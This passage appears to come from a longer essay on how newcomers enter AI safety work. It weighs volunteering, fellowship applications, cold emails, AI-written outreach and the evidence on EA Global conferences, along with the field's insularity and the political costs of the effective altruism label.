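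The best example comes from a commenter who had run Alignment Ecosystem Development, the organisation behind a set of online AI safety resources. Bryce Robertson had volunteered there competently for some time, and the commenter eventually handed him the whole organisation. One success can't show how often volunteering leads to a job, but it does illustrate how months of useful work give an employer better evidence than an application form.

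The main objection is about money. The post limits its advice to people with a financial safety net, and several commenters stressed how many people this excludes. One had seen people pressed to leave work or study even though it would have put their families in financial trouble. Others suggested doing projects in the evenings, or spending perhaps 80% of the available time on projects and 20% on applications.

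Another commenter pointed out that lobbying and policy work need contacts and credentials, and that an uninformed beginner can do harm. The author replied that help can take little effort and carry little risk, such as correcting mistakes on an organisation's website. That is sensible, but correcting a website won't teach anyone how a legislature works. A newcomer to policy may still need a fellowship that places people in government.

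A low acceptance rate is also a weaker reason not to apply than it seems. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* encourages people to compare the value of a place with the cost of their time. An applicant who spends 22 hours on MATS, values each hour at $25 and has a 5.5% chance of getting in breaks even if the place is worth $10,000 to them. The stipend alone comes to more than $17,000 over 12 weeks, although a fellow may give up other earnings. On those numbers, applying is usually worthwhile for a plausible candidate. The case for stopping is much stronger for someone who is on a fifth round of rejections and has built nothing new since the first.

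### The load on researchers

Offers of free help also take time to read, and inexperienced volunteers need supervision. The MATS interviews found that a shortage of senior people who can supervise is a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. People who send cold emails asking for mentorship are therefore asking for time that is already scarce.

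Nanda saves time by redirecting mentorship requests to MATS, which compares candidates before a mentor spends time on them. For summer 2026, MATS used language models to grade the early stages, and about 600 of the 2,200 applicants reached the mentors' own review. A newcomer who emails a MATS mentor to ask for a place is asking the mentor to repeat that sorting by hand.

At conferences, Nanda tries to estimate how much good a conversation would do, and prefers cases where advice could change a decision, such as a choice between two job offers. A single meeting at her first EA Global changed Jemima's plans. As an undergraduate, she wrote to an expert on Covid and China, whose advice led her to apply to study in Taiwan instead of China, which stayed closed.

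Nanda and Jemima encourage newcomers to write even when they are unsure, because declining a clear message takes little effort. That is fair at an event where people have signed up to meet strangers, but many people who receive cold emails never agreed to be contacted. The academic Anne-Wil Harzing writes in *Academic etiquette & service in the age of GenAI* that she would ask colleagues for favours only after building a relationship over several years, or if the work clearly benefited them too. Few newcomers could meet that standard, and an AI safety researcher who wants more colleagues may not want them to.

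AI has made it harder to tell which senders are really interested. Mentioning a detail from the recipient's work used to show interest, because finding it took time. The writer Robin Sloan describes people asking an AI system to find 500 writers and video makers, then send each a customised email promoting a project. These emails often cite obscure parts of the recipient's work, and Sloan considers them worse than ordinary bulk mail because they are dishonest. An Indiana University academic writes in *Advice for Prospective Research Students* that students can now easily generate a summary of a professor's research, and that such mass emails are extremely unlikely to get an answer. Fowlie (2026) objects in *Sincerity* that people who send AI-written emails don't mean what is in them, even when the facts are right.

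In 2026, a columnist for The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, asked students about their AI-written letters, and they said their professors had strongly encouraged them to use AI. One defence is that AI helps people who struggle with written English. The columnist thinks they should improve their English instead. That seems too harsh if the model only corrects grammar, but using AI does harm when the model makes up the student's interest.

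Nobody seems to have measured how much AI-written email reaches AI safety researchers, but research funders offer a rough parallel. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. MATS found that its reviewers were implicitly penalising applications that a detector flagged as AI-written, although it had no explicit policy. A newcomer who lets a model write the whole email may face the same penalty without knowing it.

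Original work is harder to fake than admiration. Nanda writes in his call for applicants that the ideal application to his MATS stream teaches him something new, and an email with an unexpected result can do the same. Coding agents are weakening this signal too, since Sam could now have one rerun Priya's experiment in an afternoon. But Sam would still have to notice that the wording of the prompts might matter, and be able to answer Priya's questions about the result.

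Advice to do more outreach partly defeats itself. If a researcher answers ten cold emails a month however many arrive, an increase from 100 to 200 cuts each sender's chance of a reply from 10% to 5%, and nobody gets any more help. The load on each researcher also depends on how widely newcomers spread their emails. If 100 newcomers each send 20 emails and all choose from the same 50 well-known people, each of those people gets 40 on average and would need 20 hours to give every sender a half-hour call. If the newcomers spread the same emails across 500 researchers, each would get four on average.

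Advice to write better emails has less of this problem. Clear questions take less time to answer, and honest evidence of ability helps researchers choose whom to help. Writing to junior staff uses time that would otherwise go unused, at least until everyone does it. Newcomers can limit the load by sending only a few emails, each to someone they have a particular reason to ask. If they ask several people the same question, they should say so, and tell the others once they have an answer.

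## How well do conferences and cold emails work, and for whom?

Most people who go to EA Global say it was worth their time. It is much harder to find out whether the conference helped them get a job in AI safety, because CEA mainly publishes figures on attendance, satisfaction and new contacts.

### What CEA counts

CEA has long treated new connections as the main measure of a conference. It asks attendees how many people they met and would now feel comfortable asking for a favour, then multiplies the average answer by the number of attendees. About 900 people came to EA Global London in person in 2021 and reported an average of 10.24 connections, or roughly 9,200 in total. Another 630 attended online and averaged 2.41, adding about 1,500.

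This method assumes that people who didn't answer the survey made as many connections as those who did. CEA thinks the totals are probably too high, since keen attendees are more likely both to meet people and to answer the survey. The problem was probably small in London that year, because 74% of in-person attendees responded and early respondents reported no more connections than late ones. The method can also count a connection twice, because both people may report it.

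CEA's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) reports over 18,000 attendees and 155,000 connections since 2018, or between eight and nine connections per attendee. Attendees also rated the conferences as five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time. Taken literally, this makes a three-day conference worth at least fifteen days of whatever else they would have done, which is hard to believe as an average. People can't easily judge what they would have achieved at home, and those who expected little from the event didn't go.

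Connections are also useful only if they lead to something. One regular attendee complained that CEA was measuring the quantity of connections rather than their quality, and that admitting many more junior people could raise the total while making it harder for those people to find the right senior person. CEA mostly agreed. It surveys attendees again after a few months and finds that some of their plans have gone ahead and others have faded, but far fewer people answer the second survey.

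A CEA staff member once guessed that 1–5% of connections lead to something concrete, such as a job or a joint paper. If each connection had that chance independently, someone with eight connections would have an 8–34% chance of at least one such result. The 1–5% guess may be too high. In a 2020 survey of the movement, 5.9% of respondents said they had found a valuable connection through its online forum, but the same staff member followed up with some of them and put the true share at about 2%. The staff member expected a similar drop for conferences.

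### London 2025 and after

Harling's *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) describes what was then the largest EA Global, with 1,596 attendees. Harling, who runs the series, reports that survey respondents gave a record average of 9.07 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it. But only 523 attendees (33%) responded. If the rest would have averaged 7, the average across all attendees would be about 7.7.

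Harling also guessed that more than 10,000 meetings took place that weekend. With at least two people in each, that comes to about 12 or 13 meetings per attendee. The net cost was around $850 per attendee, or $1.36 million in total. If the guess is right, each meeting cost at most about $136, not counting attendees' time or their own travel costs.

Combining that cost with the staff member's guess, and assuming eight connections per attendee, gives a cost of roughly $2,100 to $10,600 per concrete result. That would be very cheap if many of the results were jobs people would not otherwise have got, but the published figures can't show whether they were. A high score means that people liked the event, and meetings are only a step towards a job. Hiring can take months, so a survey just after the event would miss most hires. An attendee who found a job later might also have got it without going.

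CEA's closest measure of jobs is a count of people who recently used its programmes and now hold roles that clearly look high-impact. That count rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to 2,700 in 2025. But those people may have been heading for such roles anyway, and the count covers every cause, not only AI. In early 2026 a new CEA staff member said measuring career changes was a top priority.

CEA does not seem to have published survey results for its 2026 conferences. MIT FutureTech (2026), a university research group, sent eight people to the London event in May and reported meeting staff from Epoch, the World Bank and the UK government's AI safety institute, among others. So people worth meeting attend, although a newcomer may find it harder to get meetings with them than a group from MIT would.

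The figures for the smaller conferences also include nothing on jobs. Herbert's *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* reports that 517 people came to the December event, at a cost of €387 per attendee, and that 53% were at their first EAGx. Attendees gave it an average recommendation score of 8.86.

### A comparison with people who stayed at home

The organisers of the 2023 EAGx in Melbourne ran a more demanding test. They surveyed 65 attendees before the conference and 69 people, mostly from a mailing list, who didn't go. Six months later they asked the same questions again, and 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees replied. The organisers then compared how much each group had changed on 20 measures, including donations, cause priorities, volunteering and job applications.

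They found no convincing effect. Only donations differed significantly, because they fell sharply among people who had stayed at home. The organisers attributed this mainly to a few large donors who give once a year, near the end of the Australian tax year, and so had no donations to report the second time.

One question, which almost matched CEA's definition of a connection, asked how many people in the movement the respondent knew well enough to ask a favour. Attendees started with an average of 12.9, so eight lasting new connections each would have raised the average by more than half, but it didn't change significantly. Perhaps attendees lost touch with old contacts as they made new ones, or no longer felt able to ask a favour of someone they had met once for half an hour. Either way, this is good reason to doubt that most conference connections last.

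The study is too small to establish much else. A researcher calculated that it had only about a 23% chance of detecting effects of the size it seemed to show. Raising that chance to 80% would have required around 200 people in each group. The groups also differed from the start, since attendees had more friends in the movement and had applied for jobs more recently.

CEA replied that the result was useful but wouldn't change its approach. It expects much of a conference's value to come from a few people who find a new role or collaborator, and who would barely affect the study's averages. That is a fair point, because if 5% of attendees found a job through the conference, a sample of 38 would include about two of them, with a 14% chance of including none. But CEA could say the same about a conference that helped nobody, so it needs to find those few people and check what happened to them.

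Another critic pointed out that regular attendees may already be about as involved as they will ever be, so a conference could keep them involved without increasing their involvement. The organisers replied that if conferences did this, people who didn't attend should have become less involved, and they hadn't, at least within six months.

We can't learn much about newcomers from either argument, because the study didn't analyse them separately. One person who commented on it said that their first EAGx had led them towards a career in community building, while a later EA Global had mattered much less. A better study would follow first-time applicants who got in and compare those who went with those who couldn't. Too few people in a single conference's data would fall into the group who couldn't go, but CEA could combine several years of events. People who cancel because they can't afford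 to come would be an obvious comparison group, although they may differ from attendees in other ways.

### Who makes contacts, and where

In the 2024 EA Survey, which is open to anyone in the movement, 31.6% of respondents said they had made a valuable new personal connection in the past year through EA Global or EAGx. These conferences ranked just ahead of local groups and introductions through someone respondents knew. The answers depended heavily on how involved people already were.

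| Source of a valuable new connection | All respondents | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global | 20.1% | 33.9% | 1.7% |
| EAGx | 19.2% | 29.7% | 5.2% |
| Someone they already knew | 30.8% | 41.4% | 16.6% |
| Local group | 28.2% | 38.7% | 14.3% |
| None of the options listed | 30.6% | 12.6% | 54.5% |

Some of this gap is circular, because the survey gave attending an EA Global as an example of considerable engagement. People who tried a conference, disliked it and left the movement are also unlikely to have answered the survey. It covers people working on every cause, so it can't show how newcomers to AI safety fared.

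Newer members were less likely than long-standing members to have made a connection at EA Global, but there was no such gap for EAGx. New members may go to EAGx first, as CEA intends, so the gap doesn't prove that EA Global is getting worse.

Men and women were about equally likely to name the conferences as a source of connections. But 17.6% of women said the 80,000 Hours job board had helped them have an impact, against 8.1% of men. White respondents were more likely than others to credit personal contact with people in the movement (45.4% against 35.9%), and less likely to credit the job board (9.2% against 15.9%). Public job adverts may matter most to people who get less help from personal contacts, although the survey can't show why the groups differ.

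### How people get hired

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of how AI safety organisations found their current staff. The hiring managers MATS interviewed put great weight on a trusted colleague's endorsement, so contacts help. But the interviews don't show how many people got such an endorsement from someone they first met at a conference.

The best-documented cases are from CEA itself. Angelina Li volunteered at EA Global Boston in 2017, and Amy Labenz, who ran the events, noted her name as someone who had done well. Five years later, Labenz asked her to consider joining the team. Li believes she wouldn't have her current job otherwise. Labenz also used to collect photographs of attendees being hired, so some job offers happen on the spot.

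These stories show that a conference can lead to a job, but CEA chose them for an anniversary, and the jobs involved running events. Li's story is also more about someone noticing good work than about a half-hour meeting. The same is true for Bryce Robertson, who took over a set of AI safety resources after volunteering on them.

Conferences may also help employers reach people who wouldn't have looked for a job. After an EAGx in Rotterdam, CEA emailed some vacancies to 100 attendees who were interested in entrepreneurship, and 13 applied. CEA didn't yet know whether anyone had got a job.

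There is even less evidence about cold emails. The available reply rates come from other kinds of sender, and getting a reply is only an early step towards getting a job. The closest thing to a test is a CEA team's search, lasting more than four months, for an online service that could produce as many connections as an EA Global. A directory of people in London who were open to being contacted produced only about 40 messages a year, even though local organisers promoted it heavily. A map of forum users produced a couple of messages a month.

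The team also ran a month-long trial that put people interested in preventing pandemics in touch with specialists. There were signs that participants made minor changes to their plans, and a senior person who reviewed the results thought the benefits were worth about as much as the advisers' time. This modest result came from advisers who had volunteered, unlike a researcher who gets an unexpected email.

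The team thought this was because a conference gets everyone to set aside the same few days for talking, so people ask for meetings they otherwise wouldn't, and busy people accept. Few people write outside a conference, but some of those who do get a lot out of it. The team spoke to 17 people, including heavy users of the forum's messaging, and some had found collaborators or spotted new talent. But the team had sought out people who sent many messages, so their success is weak evidence of how the average sender fares.

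### Is the field too closed?

Some data support critics who call AI safety insular. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites survey figures showing that people in the effective altruism movement are 68.8% male, 75% white and about 70% left-leaning, with an average age of 32.4. Employers who rely on recommendations from this group will tend to hear about similar people. This may save time but miss good candidates whom nobody in the network has met.

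Distance makes this worse, because the next two EA Globals are in San Francisco and London, and someone in Lagos or Manila has to pay the fare and perhaps get a visa. EAGx events reduce the problem, and 2025 had new ones in Nigeria and São Paulo. But a regional event won't necessarily attract the hiring managers an applicant most wants to meet.

Shared assumptions are harder to measure. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has become too friendly with AI companies and too willing to let AI systems take over from humans. A newcomer who is unsure whether to work at one of those companies should take this criticism seriously, because many people giving advice at EA Global may have friends or former colleagues there.

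The usual defence is that trust and shared context make the meetings useful. Charlotte Darnell, who often hosts a workshop for first-timers, says in CEA's anniversary post that newcomers are surprised to find the event isn't transactional. She says experienced people help them because they all want the same thing. This is plausible, since two people with half an hour can't do much for a newcomer's plan if they spend the first twenty minutes arguing about whether advanced AI is dangerous. But people who agree on that are also less likely to question it, so EA Global is probably a better place to choose between two safety projects than to decide whether to work on AI safety at all.

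### The cost of the label

In September 2026 the US government began attacking effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Emil Michael, a senior official there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called groups linked to the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, also describes the administration casting effective altruists as the enemy.

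Effective altruism also has critics on the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. So being associated with effective altruism could still hurt someone who works for the administration's opponents.

No one seems to have documented a case of somebody losing a policy job because they went to an EA Global, but the risk is easy to see for anyone who wants a political appointment or a Defense Department post. Attending doesn't make someone a member of the effective altruism movement, but a hostile colleague may treat it as if it does. The risk probably matters much less for technical work, since many people from the movement already work at the leading AI companies. In May 2026, before the attacks began, MIT FutureTech openly announced that it had attended EA Global.

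Concern about AI is also much more widespread than effective altruism. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Someone can therefore work on AI policy, and explain why, without mentioning the movement.

### Ways in that don't depend on EA

People don't need an affiliation to send a cold email to the first author of a paper. Technical people can also meet safety researchers at NeurIPS or ICML, where they can discuss a result without first showing that they understand effective altruism. People interested in policy can look for jobs with legislators, regulators or universities, where they can gain experience that would still be useful if they later moved to a different issue.

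Mid-career professionals can also apply to Successif, which helps them move into work on AI risk. Its advisers usually have several calls with each person over a few months, which allows much more follow-up than a conference meeting. A staff member has said that it admits a high share of applicants.

EA funding is harder to avoid than EA conferences. Funders linked to the movement have paid for AI safety work for years, so a newcomer who never attends an EA conference may still end up at an organisation those funders support. People worried about the EA label may want to check who funds an employer as well as who runs an event.
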